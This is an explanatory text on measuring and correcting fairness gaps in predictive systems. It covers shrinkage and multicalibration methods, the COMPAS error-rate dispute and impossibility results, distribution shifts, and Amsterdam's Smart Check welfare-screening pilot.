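When collecting more data is impractical, evaluators can improve their estimates by borrowing information from other groups. The simplest method is shrinkage, which moves each group's measured rate towards the average of all groups and moves small groups furthest. In the version called empirical Bayes, the estimate is

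average + w × (measured rate − average), with w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n).

Here n is the number of people in the group, σ² measures how much individual results vary, and τ measures how much the groups' true rates differ. The evaluator estimates τ by comparing the spread of the measured rates with the spread that chance alone would produce and attributing the excess to real differences.

Suppose the average error rate is 10%, so σ² is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and that true rates typically differ from the average by three percentage points, so τ² is 0.0009. Then w = n / (n + 100). Three groups with the same measured error rate get very different estimates:

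| People | Errors | Measured rate | Weight w | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 30% | 9% | 11.8% |
| 100 | 30 | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| 900 | 270 | 30% | 90% | 28% |

If few groups have error rates near 30%, three errors among ten people are weak evidence that a group's true rate is 30%. Under these assumptions, the measured rate for a group of ten is typically off by about 9.5 percentage points, and shrinking it toward the average across groups reduces this to about 2.9 points.

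### Structured regression over attributes

Shrinking every group's estimate towards a single average takes no account of the characteristics that groups share. For the six Hispanic women aged 80 or over, the results of the 614 other women in that age band may be a better guide than the average for all patients.

Herlihy and colleagues use this information to estimate each group's rate from a baseline, an effect for each attribute and an adjustment for the particular combination. If the baseline error rate is 10%, and being Hispanic adds one percentage point, being a woman two and being 80 or over four, the estimate for these women starts at 17%. The results for these women can then raise or lower that estimate.

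Fitting all these parts freely would simply reproduce the measured rates, so the method penalizes large effects. It chooses them to minimize

Σ (estimate − measured rate)² / variance + λ × (sum of the absolute sizes of the effects),

where the first sum runs over all groups. Dividing by the variance gives small groups less influence. With λ at zero, every group keeps its measured rate, and with a very large λ, every group gets the same estimate. The researchers chose λ by repeatedly fitting the model to nine tenths of the data and checking its predictions on the rest.

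They tested the method on 20 samples of 5,000 drawn from about 74,000 hospital admissions, so they could compare each estimate with the rate in the full data. For groups of 25 or fewer, structured regression was far more accurate than the measured rates. Two simpler shrinkage methods, including empirical Bayes, did almost as well. The confidence intervals shrank by at most 20%, much less than the errors did, so even the better estimates remained very uncertain for the smallest groups.

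### SureMap and evaluations by several clients

*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) introduces a related method. It also builds a group's rate from effects for age, sex and so on, but it estimates how large each type of effect tends to be. If error rates vary a lot with age and little with sex, it shrinks differences between age bands less than differences between the sexes. It chooses how much to shrink each type of effect using Stein's unbiased risk estimate, a formula that estimates the error of the shrunken rates without setting any data aside.

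In tests on hospital records and on a language model that predicted people's incomes, SureMap was more accurate than structured regression and the other methods, with the largest gains in small groups. On speech recognition, it did about as well as an older shrinkage method, and when data were extremely scarce, using the overall rate as the estimate for every group worked best.

SureMap can also combine evaluations from several clients that use the same system. Each client shares only the average result and number of cases for each group. Khodak and colleagues trained an income model on Californian census data and treated 50 other states and territories as clients. With a tenth of the data available, sharing typically halved the error of the measured rates and improved the estimates in all but two places. Even data from one other client helped. A vendor could collect these figures fairly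 easily, though clients might be reluctant to share bad results.

### When shrinkage hides a failure

These methods are more accurate on average because they assume that groups resemble one another, so they are most likely to worsen the estimate for a small group that differs from the rest. In the example above, if a group of ten had a true error rate of 30%, its estimate would be 11.8% on average, and the evaluator might overlook a serious failure. Khodak and colleagues warn that SureMap is biased towards finding less disparity, and recommend checking confidence intervals as well as the estimates. In the speech data, structured regression lowered the estimated error rate for Black men, who had the highest rate, and raised it for white women, who had the lowest.

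Using attributes to estimate a group's error rate helps only if their effects roughly add up. In the test of British police face search, at a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. Adding separate effects for ethnicity and sex, with equal weight on all six groups, would give 6.4% and 3.9%. With enough data, the adjustment for each combination of attributes corrects this error, but in a small sample the penalty keeps that adjustment small. The extreme case is when differences between groups cancel out in the averages for each attribute, because the separate effects are then zero.

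Evaluators who publish a shrunken estimate should therefore also publish the measured rate, its interval and the number of people measured. A better remedy is to recruit more people from small groups, as the laboratory did with Black women for the police test.

### Multicalibration

The methods so far measure a system's performance, whereas multicalibration changes its scores so that they are accurate for many groups at once. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* because calibration for a few large groups still allows unfair treatment. If half of a minority's borrowers are certain to repay and half are certain to default, a score of 0.5 for all of them is perfectly calibrated for the minority as a whole, but it treats the reliable half as bad risks.

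Multicalibration requires calibration for every group in a large collection. The groups can overlap, and the collection might contain every group that a combination of four recorded attributes can define. For every group S and every score v, it requires that

| average true risk of the members of S with score v − v | ≤ α,

where α is the permitted error. The definition allows exceptions for up to a share α of each group, and the learning guarantee covers only groups above a minimum size.

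The correcting algorithm works through the collection looking for a group whose scores are wrong, shifts those scores by the size of the error, and starts again. Suppose that 200 loan applicants have a score of 0.2, and that the collection contains women, men, people under 30 and people aged 30 or over:

| | Under 30 | 30 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Women who default | 20 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Men who default | 10 of 50 | 5 of 50 |

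The score is right overall, since 40 of the 200 default. But 25% of the women and 15% of the men do, so the algorithm changes their scores to 0.25 and 0.15. Next it checks the age groups at each new score. Among people under 30 with a score of 0.25, 40% default, so their score becomes 0.40. Men under 30 end up at 0.20, and everyone aged 30 or over at 0.10. Women under 30 get an accurate score even though the collection did not list them as a group.

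A correction for one group can worsen the calibration of another, but each correction reduces the average squared error between the scores and the true risks. That error cannot fall below zero, so the process must stop. For the same reason, multicalibrating an existing model reduces its accuracy little, if at all, and large changes to its scores are improvements. However, the guarantee depends on the recorded outcomes, so multicalibration would not have corrected the bias in the health-risk score trained on costs.

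### What multicalibration costs in data

Each of the last corrections in the example is based on only 50 people, so a 10% default rate among them is uncertain by about eight percentage points. In practice, the algorithm sorts scores into bands, and every band within every group needs enough people, or the algorithm will adjust scores in response to chance variation.

Under the guarantee of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, the amount of data needed for multicalibration grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, so going from 40 groups to 1,600 only doubles it. Reducing the error takes much more data. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proved that the amount needed grows with the cube of 1/error, compared with the square for ordinary calibration. Under the original algorithm's guarantee, converted to the same measure of error, it grows with the seventh power. Halving the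 permitted error therefore takes about four times as much data for ordinary calibration, eight times for multicalibration with the best possible algorithm and 128 times under the original guarantee. The cube applies when the number of groups can grow as the permitted error shrinks. For a short, fixed list of groups, the square is enough.

The first methods to reach the cube used random scores, so two identical applicants could get different scores. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (Globus-Harris and Livni Navon, 2026) reports a newer method that reaches it without randomness.

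### Tests on real data

Data used to correct a model's scores are usually not available for training it. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, tested whether holding back data for correction is worthwhile in more than 45,000 runs, with 10 to 20 groups in each data set. On tabular data, such as census and loan records, simple neural networks were often nearly multicalibrated after ordinary training, and correcting them did not improve the result for the worst-off group. Multicalibration algorithms helped more with large image and language models. Standard calibration methods, which ignore groups, sometimes did nearly as well as these algorithms.

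A newer method, described in *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025), has done better. It feeds a model's current score back into a learning algorithm as an extra input, so that the algorithm can find combinations of score and attributes where the model is wrong. It repeats this until results on held-out data stop improving. The user names the attributes that matter but doesn't have to list the groups.

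On 11 data sets, MCGrad reduced the worst error across a very large number of automatically generated groups by 56% on average and never increased it. The original algorithm reduced it by 1.4% on average and increased it on four data sets. On short lists of groups chosen in advance, the original algorithm reduced the worst error by 36% and MCGrad by 54%. The original algorithm's weak result on the automatically generated groups therefore seems to come mostly from groups that nobody had specified for it to protect.

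Most of the researchers work for Meta, which uses MCGrad in hundreds of models. In live tests, MCGrad beat a standard calibration method on 24 of 27 models. The tests measured overall performance, so they show that the method is useful to the company but not how particular groups fared.

Globus-Harris and Livni Navon have since proved that this kind of feedback can protect every group in a collection if the learning algorithm is flexible enough, but a more flexible algorithm needs more data. The 56% figure is also not very informative about very small groups, because Tax and colleagues divide each group's error by the amount that chance could explain. A ten-point error in a group of 30 people therefore counts for much less than the same error in a group of 30,000.

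## What a gap between groups does and does not show

A test with enough people can establish that a system really does perform worse for one group. Many readers would conclude that the system is unfair, but that conclusion needs three more premises:

1. The measure that shows the gap is the right one for judging fairness.
2. The gap comes from a fault in the system, so a fair system would not have it.
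3. The test data cover the right people and record what really happened to them.

Each of these is true in some cases. In the dispute over the criminal risk score COMPAS, people mainly disagreed about the right measure.

### Two sets of figures about COMPAS

Some US courts use COMPAS to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. Scores run from 1 to 10, and the developer, Northpointe, labels 1 to 4 as low risk. In 2016, ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked which of them had a new arrest within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats every score above 4 as a flag:

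| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| True positive rate | 72% | 52% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged. ProPublica concluded that the score was biased. In its *Response to ProPublica*, equivant "unequivocally" rejected that conclusion, citing the score's precision, which was about the same for both groups. Other researchers found that the score was also calibrated across the two groups.

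Both sides reported correct figures. The false positive rate matters to a defendant who will not reoffend, while precision matters to a judge deciding how far to trust a flag.

Critics also objected that a cutoff of 4 was too low and preferred 7. But Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used the same data and found that the gap in error rates remained with a cutoff of 7. The exact percentages are less certain because Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important error in ProPublica's two-year data sets, but the conflict between the measures doesn't depend on those percentages.

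### Why the figures had to conflict

Take N people, of whom a share p have the predicted outcome. The system correctly flags N × p × TPR of them, where TPR is the true positive rate. If PPV is the precision, there are (1 − PPV) / PPV mistaken flags for every correct one. At a precision of 0.6, for example, there are two mistaken flags for every three correct ones. Dividing the number of mistaken flags by the N × (1 − p) people without the outcome gives the false positive rate:

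FPR = (p / (1 − p)) × ((1 − PPV) / PPV) × TPR.

Because this identity comes from counting alone, it holds for any system and for human judgments too. Here is what it implies for two groups with the same precision, 0.6, and the same true positive rate, 0.7:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People with the outcome | 500 | 300 |
| Correct flags | 350 | 210 |
| Mistaken flags | 233 | 140 |
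| People without the outcome | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 47% | 20% |

Group A has more correct flags and therefore more mistaken ones, and the mistaken ones fall on fewer people. A different shared threshold would not remove the problem. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) plots a calibrated score for groups with these two base rates and reports a higher false positive rate for the first group at every threshold.

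The difference in base rates also accounts for most of the gap in the COMPAS figures. If Black defendants had the same base rate as white defendants but kept their own precision and true positive rate, the formula would give them a false positive rate of 27% instead of 45%. The remaining difference from the white rate of 23% arises mainly because, among defendants who were arrested again, COMPAS had flagged a larger share of Black defendants than of white defendants.

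### What the impossibility results rule out

Chouldechova used the identity to prove that precision, the true positive rate and the false positive rate cannot all be equal across groups with different base rates. This applies only to systems that make some correct and some mistaken flags, since a system that never flags anyone by mistake has a false positive rate of zero for every group.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without a threshold. They wanted a score to be calibrated within each group, to have the same average in both groups among people with the outcome, and to have the same average in both groups among people without it. Call these two averages a and b. In a calibrated score, a group's average score equals its base rate, so

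p = p × a + (1 − p) × b, which rearranges to p × (1 − a + b) = b.

This can hold at two different values of p only if b and 1 − a + b are both zero. Then a is 1, so prediction is perfect: everyone with the outcome scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. The three conditions are therefore compatible only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that if the conditions nearly hold, the data must be close to one of those two cases.

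*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) reports that researchers studying educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s had already found that several definitions of fairness conflict.

### What the results leave possible

A developer can still equalize some of the measures by letting another differ. If COMPAS had had the same precision and false positive rate for Black defendants in Broward County as it had for white defendants, it would have missed about 70% of the Black defendants who were later arrested again, instead of 28%.

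Letting precision differ is less drastic. According to ProPublica's *Bias in criminal risk scores is mathematically inevitable researchers say*, Chouldechova reinterpreted the COMPAS scores so that errors were equally common for both groups. Precision stayed at 59% for white defendants and rose from 63% to 69% for Black defendants. By ProPublica's counts, matching the white error rates exactly would mistakenly flag about 380 fewer Black defendants but miss about 375 more who had a new arrest. It would also require a different cutoff for each group, so two defendants with the same score could get different labels.

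Allowing a small difference between groups on one measure can considerably reduce the difference on another. In the example with base rates of 50% and 30%, a precision of 0.65 for group A and 0.55 for group B would reduce the gap in false positive rates from 27 percentage points to 13. Bell, Bynum and Drushchak (2023) show in *The Possibility of Fairness* that slightly relaxed criteria make many models acceptable on several measures at once. How far this helps depends on the difference in base rates and on how large a gap people will tolerate.

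The proofs also assume fixed base rates, although people may change their behavior in response to a system. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) considers people who weigh the burden of following a rule against the consequences of being flagged. By changing those consequences, a designer can sometimes make the groups' base rates equal, so that precision and both error rates are equal too. But if following the rule is systematically more burdensome for one group, this works only with higher stakes for that group, which many people would also consider unfair.

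### Choosing between the measures

An unavoidable gap can still do harm. Chouldechova imagines a court that gives flagged defendants the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who don't reoffend, the average difference in penalty between groups is then

(maximum − minimum) × (difference in false positive rates).

If a flag added 12 months, the COMPAS gap would mean about two and a half extra months on average for Black defendants with no new arrest. More serious criminal histories do not fully explain this gap. After adjusting for age, sex, earlier offenses and the seriousness of the charge, Chouldechova found that the odds of a mistaken flag were still 1.7 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, down from 2.6 times before the adjustment.

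The computer scientist Nathan Srebro told ProPublica that error rates should be equal because otherwise one group ends up "paying the price for the uncertainty" of the algorithm. The case for calibration is that a score should mean the same thing for everyone. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if it doesn't, a decision-maker has a reason to treat people with the same score differently. Srebro's argument seems stronger when a flag leads to punishment, because the false positive rate describes the risk to people who have done nothing to deserve it. Amsterdam had to choose between measures in a similar way for its welfare model.

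Using more measures doesn't avoid the choice. Smola and Smola proved that if two groups' data differ at all, a system that passes every fairness criterion on a finite list will still fail some other criterion, even if the groups have equal base rates. That criterion may have nothing to do with real harm. An evaluator who keeps adding measures will therefore eventually find a gap, so a gap on some measure is weak evidence unless there was a reason to choose that measure.

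### Why the best possible predictor can have a gap

Even a gap on the right measure may not come from a fault in the system. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even the best possible predictor, which gives each person the true risk for their inputs, generally performs differently across groups whose data differ. More data would not remove this gap. Which measures stay equal across groups depends on how the groups differ.

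Under covariate shift, the groups have different inputs, but the same inputs carry the same risk in every group. Suppose that 40% of patients with high blood pressure and 5% of other patients will have a stroke, whichever group they belong to. High blood pressure is more common in group A, and a hospital flags everyone who has it:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with high blood pressure | 600 | 200 |
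| Patients with normal blood pressure | 400 | 800 |
| Strokes | 260 | 120 |
| False positive rate | 360 of 740 (49%) | 120 of 880 (14%) |
| True positive rate | 240 of 260 (92%) | 80 of 120 (67%) |

Every patient's score is exactly right, yet the false positive rate is more than three times as high in group A. Calibration should stay equal here. Precision is also equal, but only because all the flagged patients have the same score. If their scores varied, precision could differ between the groups too.

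Label shift means that the outcome is more common in one group, but people with the outcome have the same distribution of inputs in every group, and so do people without it. For example, an infection might be more common in one town but cause the same symptoms in both. Suppose a system that doesn't know where patients live flags 90% of infected people and 10% of healthy people. Its error rates are the same in both towns, but its precision, the share of flags that are correct, differs. Precision is 69% if 20% of the town has the infection, and 16% if 2% does.

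If the developer adds the patient's town as an input, the system can give the same symptoms a higher score where the infection is common. The scores are then calibrated in each town, but the error rates are no longer equal. Making a system more accurate can therefore create a gap in error rates.

Under outcome shift, the groups have the same range of inputs, but the same inputs go with different risks because the system lacks some relevant information. For example, two equally large groups of asthma patients might have the same age, medication and lung function, but one lives with more air pollution. If 30% of that group and 10% of the other will have an attack, a system without data on pollution or group membership will give everyone a risk score of 20%. That score is wrong for both groups, so the gap in calibration points to a real weakness in the system. Recording pollution, or at least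 group membership, would improve the predictions.

| How the groups differ | What should stay equal if the best predictor ignores group membership | What should stay equal if it uses group membership |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Calibration | Calibration |
| Label shift | True and false positive rates | Calibration |
| Outcome shift | None of these in general | Calibration |

Real groups can differ in several ways at once. The same disease can also look different in different groups, as a rash may on lighter and darker skin. Pfohl and colleagues call this presentation shift. When it occurs, we cannot expect a predictor that ignores group membership to have equal error rates or equal calibration across groups.

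### Weighted evaluation

To test whether a particular difference between groups accounts for a gap, Pfohl and colleagues compare each group with a weighted version of the whole population. The evaluator picks a variable V, such as blood pressure, and gives each person a weight proportional to

P(group A | V),

which is the share of people with the same value of V who belong to group A. The weighted population then has the same mix of V as group A. If the system performs the same in both, V accounts for the gap.

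In the stroke example, group A contains 600 of the 800 patients with high blood pressure, so each of the 800 gets a weight of 3/4. It contains 400 of the 1,200 patients without high blood pressure, so each of the 1,200 gets a weight of 1/3. The weighted population then has 600 patients with high blood pressure and 400 without, like group A. Its false positive rate is 49%, the same as group A's, so blood pressure accounts for the whole gap. If patients in group A had more strokes than others with the same blood pressure, some difference would usually remain.

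Setting V to all of the system's inputs tests for covariate shift, and setting it to the recorded outcome tests for label shift, provided in both cases that the system does not use group membership. Setting V to the score tests whether people with the same score have the same outcomes in every group, much like an ordinary calibration check.

Pfohl and colleagues tested the method on artificial data for each kind of difference, using 50,000 people for training and 20,000 for testing. The results generally matched their theory. They then used Californian census records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 and whether they had public health insurance. For income, differences in the inputs explained much of the gap between racial and ethnic groups, and adding race and ethnicity to the inputs improved predictions only slightly. For insurance, adding race and ethnicity improved predictions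 for nearly every group, and differences in the other inputs generally did not explain the gaps. The groups probably differed in something the insurance model's inputs did not capture. Nobody knows the true causes of the gaps in the census data, so this experiment can't confirm whether the method identified them correctly.

A weighted evaluation can also make a bad system look acceptable. Suppose the hospital's system had learned nothing about high blood pressure and flagged nobody. It would be right about 74% of patients in group A and 88% in group B. Weighting would attribute the whole gap to blood pressure, because the system misses everyone with high blood pressure in both groups. A better system could have prevented strokes in both groups, especially group A. Pfohl and colleagues warn that the method cannot distinguish such failures from gaps that even the best predictor would have.

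Another weakness is that the method is least informative about inputs when they contain the strongest proxies for group membership. If membership can be predicted almost perfectly from the inputs, as sex can from chest X-rays, hardly anyone outside the group has comparable inputs. The weighted population then consists almost entirely of the group, so the comparison finds no difference, regardless of what the system does.

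### Equal figures can hide harm

Equal results don't prove that a system is fair either. Giving everyone the same score produces equal selection and error rates, but the score is useless. The health-risk score was calibrated to cost for both Black and white patients, but it underestimated how ill Black patients were.

Selection can hide harm even if the recorded outcomes are accurate. In one example, two groups each contain 1,000 patients with the same test result, 200 of whom are ill. A hospital's records cover 80% of the healthy patients in both groups, but only 50% of the ill patients in group A and 25% of those in group B. (These proportions come from one of the simulations by Pfohl and colleagues.) In the records, 14% of group A and 7% of group B are ill, although the true rate is 20% in both. A system that uses group membership can match the records perfectly and pass a calibration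 check for each group, yet underestimate the risk in group B by almost two thirds.

The harm from selective data depends on what determines who is included. If inclusion depends only on the inputs or group membership, the best predictor that uses both remains accurate for the whole population. If inclusion also depends on the outcome, scores can be wrong, and if that dependence differs between groups, the size of the errors can differ too. The evaluator cannot detect this from the selected data and needs outside information about the people who are missing.

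Balancing the test data can also hide a disparity between groups. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) describes research by Sariola and colleagues on hiring data. After they resampled the data to equalize the base rates, the usual measures suggested parity, but data from an audit study still showed a disparity of about 10%.

Flawed records can produce a gap as well as hide one. Suppose half of the people in each of two groups reoffend, and a system flags 70% of those who reoffend and 20% of everyone else in both groups. The police catch 80% of reoffenders in group A and 50% in group B. A flagged person who reoffends without getting caught counts as a false positive, so the measured false positive rate is 28% for group A and 37% for group B, although the true rate is 20% for both.

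This could matter for COMPAS, because ProPublica counted new arrests, not new crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes. If police catch Black reoffenders more often than white ones, the true gap in false positive rates could be larger than the measured one.

### How often measures disagree in practice

COMPAS shows that measures can conflict, but not how often they do. In *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, Alsayed (2026) tried to measure this with two face recognition models. The paper's disagreement index is zero when all measures agree and has no fixed upper limit. At the thresholds reported, it was between 1.10 and 1.14 for one model and between 0.99 and 1.05 for the other. Alsayed interprets values above 1 as substantial disagreement.

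These figures are much weaker evidence than they seem. Alsayed grouped people by the first letter of their names, not by a demographic trait. In the paper's example, four groups rank in the same order from best to worst on accuracy, false positives and false negatives. But the formula as printed treats high accuracy and low error as opposite rankings, which gives an index of 0.91. Replacing accuracy with overall error lowers the index to 0.02.

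The example's figures are also inconsistent. One group has a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 3%, so its accuracy must be between 95% and 97%, but the table lists 90%. The study therefore gives little reason to think that measures usually disagree about real demographic groups.

An older comparison suggests that many fairness measures largely duplicate one another. *Fair Enough* (2021) applied 26 measures to seven data sets and sorted them into seven clusters. In six of the clusters, the measures typically all agreed on whether a model was fair. Some of this agreement is to be expected because the clusters group similar measures. Still, the results suggest that reporting ten measures from one cluster adds little information, while comparing measures from different clusters can reveal a real conflict.

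### Who should have to explain a gap

One view is that a gap should be presumed unfair unless the system's owner can show otherwise. The owner usually has the data to investigate, while the people affected see only their own results. If critics had to prove the cause first, companies could protect themselves by not looking for it. Gender Shades did not establish what caused the gaps it found, but Microsoft soon eliminated most of its errors on darker-skinned women, so most of that gap was avoidable.

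Others argue that a gap means little without knowing what caused it. As Kleinberg and colleagues point out, almost any risk score, whether from a person or an algorithm, is open to reasonable criticism for bias on some measure. If every gap proved unfairness, finding one would not distinguish good systems from bad ones. Forcing the figures to be equal across groups can also do harm, for example by making a system miss more sick patients in one group.

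But causal accounts depend on assumptions about the data, and a company can choose assumptions that suit it. Even a correct account may only trace the gap to another disparity. If high blood pressure explains a gap in stroke predictions, someone still has to ask why high blood pressure is more common in one group, and retraining the system won't make it less common.

The case for presuming that a gap signals a problem is strongest when the correct answer has little to do with a group's circumstances. Whether two photographs show the same person does not depend on poverty or policing, so a large gap in face recognition accuracy calls for an explanation even before anyone knows its cause. Rates of arrest, illness and loan default often differ between groups, so a gap in some measure of a system that predicts them is much less informative by itself. The size of the gap still matters, as does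 whether it appears in the measure that should have been equal across groups.

Pfohl and colleagues recommend using weighted comparisons alongside ordinary disaggregated evaluation. Together, they can test a system owner's explanation for a gap. If a hospital attributes its gap entirely to blood pressure, for example, weighting by blood pressure should remove the gap. If a gap remains, blood pressure is not the whole explanation.

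## Correcting a measured gap in Amsterdam's welfare model

If a gap between groups calls for a correction, the system's owner has to choose one and test whether it works. Amsterdam tried this with Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications. The city gave its code and documents to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, and ran the newsroom's tests on records that privacy law prevented it from sharing. Outsiders can therefore follow the attempt from the first model to the live trial.

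### A model for screening applications

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to an investigator, who can request bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. An investigation can delay payments. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first reading. It wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of investigations, and it projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

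The city had reason to be careful. The Dutch national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in child care benefits, and the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

Smart Check used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. None was a protected attribute, and the developers also avoided likely proxies for protected attributes, such as postal codes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that mostly adds up a separate contribution from each input, so that staff could see what had raised a score. The model flagged every application that scored above 0.56. One employee then checked whether the flag was justified, another investigated and a third made the decision, according to *Researchworthiness*,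 an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register.

The target came from about 3,400 past investigations, which the city had labeled "investigation-worthy" or not. More than half were labeled investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in ordinary practice. The records therefore covered mainly people someone had already found suspicious. The city also admitted that the labels were open to interpretation.

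### Four measures of the first model

Lighthouse Reports compared the first model's results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |

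Applicants from both groups could object to the model. A larger share of flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, while non-Dutch applicants with correct applications had a 44% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for their Dutch counterparts. Both disparities occurred because the base rates differed. The figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the others were investigation-worthy. These rates are so high that the figures probably describe past investigations rather than ordinary applications.

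The city chose to equalize wrong flags as a share of everyone in each group, because a needless investigation harms the person investigated and the city wanted all groups to bear that burden equally. It decided against equalizing the share of flags that were wrong because it thought that measure was mainly about the model's efficiency. The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), a general guide for its developers, points out that the chosen measure requires only the number of wrong flags and the size of the group, so the city can calculate it without knowing how many cases the model missed.

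But if the model had wrongly flagged the same share of all applicants in each group, non-Dutch applicants with correct applications would still have faced a higher risk than their Dutch counterparts. Applications were in order for 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants. Wrongly flagging 13.7% of each group would therefore have meant flagging 26% of the Dutch applicants with correct applications and 34% of the non-Dutch ones.

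The handbook also tells developers to ask whether they trust the labels before choosing an error-based measure. If they don't, it suggests asking whether the model would decide differently about the same person if they belonged to another group. The city had doubts about its own labels, so its guidance gave it a reason to be wary of every row in the table except the first.

### Testing the model and the caseworkers

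To test the model on more typical cases, the city ran it on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Specialists reinvestigated the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. By the city's measure, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

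The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which organizations rarely do before they deploy a system. It found a bias in the opposite direction from the model's: caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Lighthouse Reports judged that the model was more biased against vulnerable groups overall than the caseworkers were.

### How reweighting works

The team expected the city to cancel the project unless it could correct the bias. It used reweighting, which makes some training records count for more than others. The usual formula, which produces the pattern of weights that Lighthouse Reports describes, is

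weight = (group's share of all records × outcome's share of all records) / share of records with both.

The top of the fraction is how common the combination of group and outcome would be if the two were unrelated. As an invented example, suppose that the training data contain 600 people with a Western nationality, 300 of them investigation-worthy, and 400 people with a non-Western nationality, 300 of them also investigation-worthy.

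| | Records | Weight | Records × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation-worthy | 300 | 1.2 | 360 |
| Western, not investigation-worthy | 300 | 0.8 | 240 |
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 300 | 0.8 | 240 |
| Non-Western, not investigation-worthy | 100 | 1.6 | 160 |

Weighting changes the share of investigation-worthy applicants from 50% in the Western group and 75% in the non-Western group to 60% in both. During training, a mistake about a non-Western applicant with a correct application then counts twice as much as the same mistake about a Western applicant. An input that predicted the target only because it revealed nationality no longer helps the model, while an input that predicts errors within each group still does. The city needed to know people's nationality to calculate the weights, but not to score new applicants.

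After the correction, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants in the test data, as the city had wanted. In internal tests, it was also 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. The city stated in the Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on "almost all sensitive characteristics".

The city had not checked the model for bias based on parenthood. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and Lighthouse Reports found that reweighting widened the gap. This can happen because reweighting changes how much each input counts for everyone, whatever their nationality. Reweighting did not change the gap between men and women.

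The weights balance the records only for the groups that somebody chose. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal results for migrants and non-migrants do not guarantee equal results for migrant women, or for migrant women in a particular neighborhood.

### The gaps reverse in the live pilot

The city then used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. Lighthouse Reports dates this pilot to June to August 2023, although the city's own accounts put its start in April. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants. The number of investigations rose, and each was about as likely as before to find a problem.

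The city's account is more favorable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, a city research platform, the final evaluation found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The published summaries do not explain why the two accounts differ.

It is also unclear whether the city could compare the model with caseworkers on the same applications. Lighthouse Reports says it could not, because the model fully replaced the caseworkers' first reading, but the Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing each application at the same time. The register entry may partly explain the conflict, because staff checked the applications that the model flagged and could still refer others for investigation. If the pilot worked this way, the city would have learned about most wrong flags but only some of the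 missed cases.

In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city council agreed the following April.

### What could have gone wrong

Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was probably too low, since the model had learned from records in which problems were much more common than among ordinary applications. Suppose that half of the training records were worth investigating but only 7% of ordinary applications are. A score of 0.56 would mean a 56% chance that a training record was worth investigating, but only about a 9% chance for an ordinary application, because the starting odds are 7 to 93 instead of 1 to 1. The model would then flag many people who were very unlikely to have made a serious error.

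A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but it might not have closed the new gaps, because a low threshold does not by itself explain why the extra mistakes disproportionately affected women and Dutch applicants.

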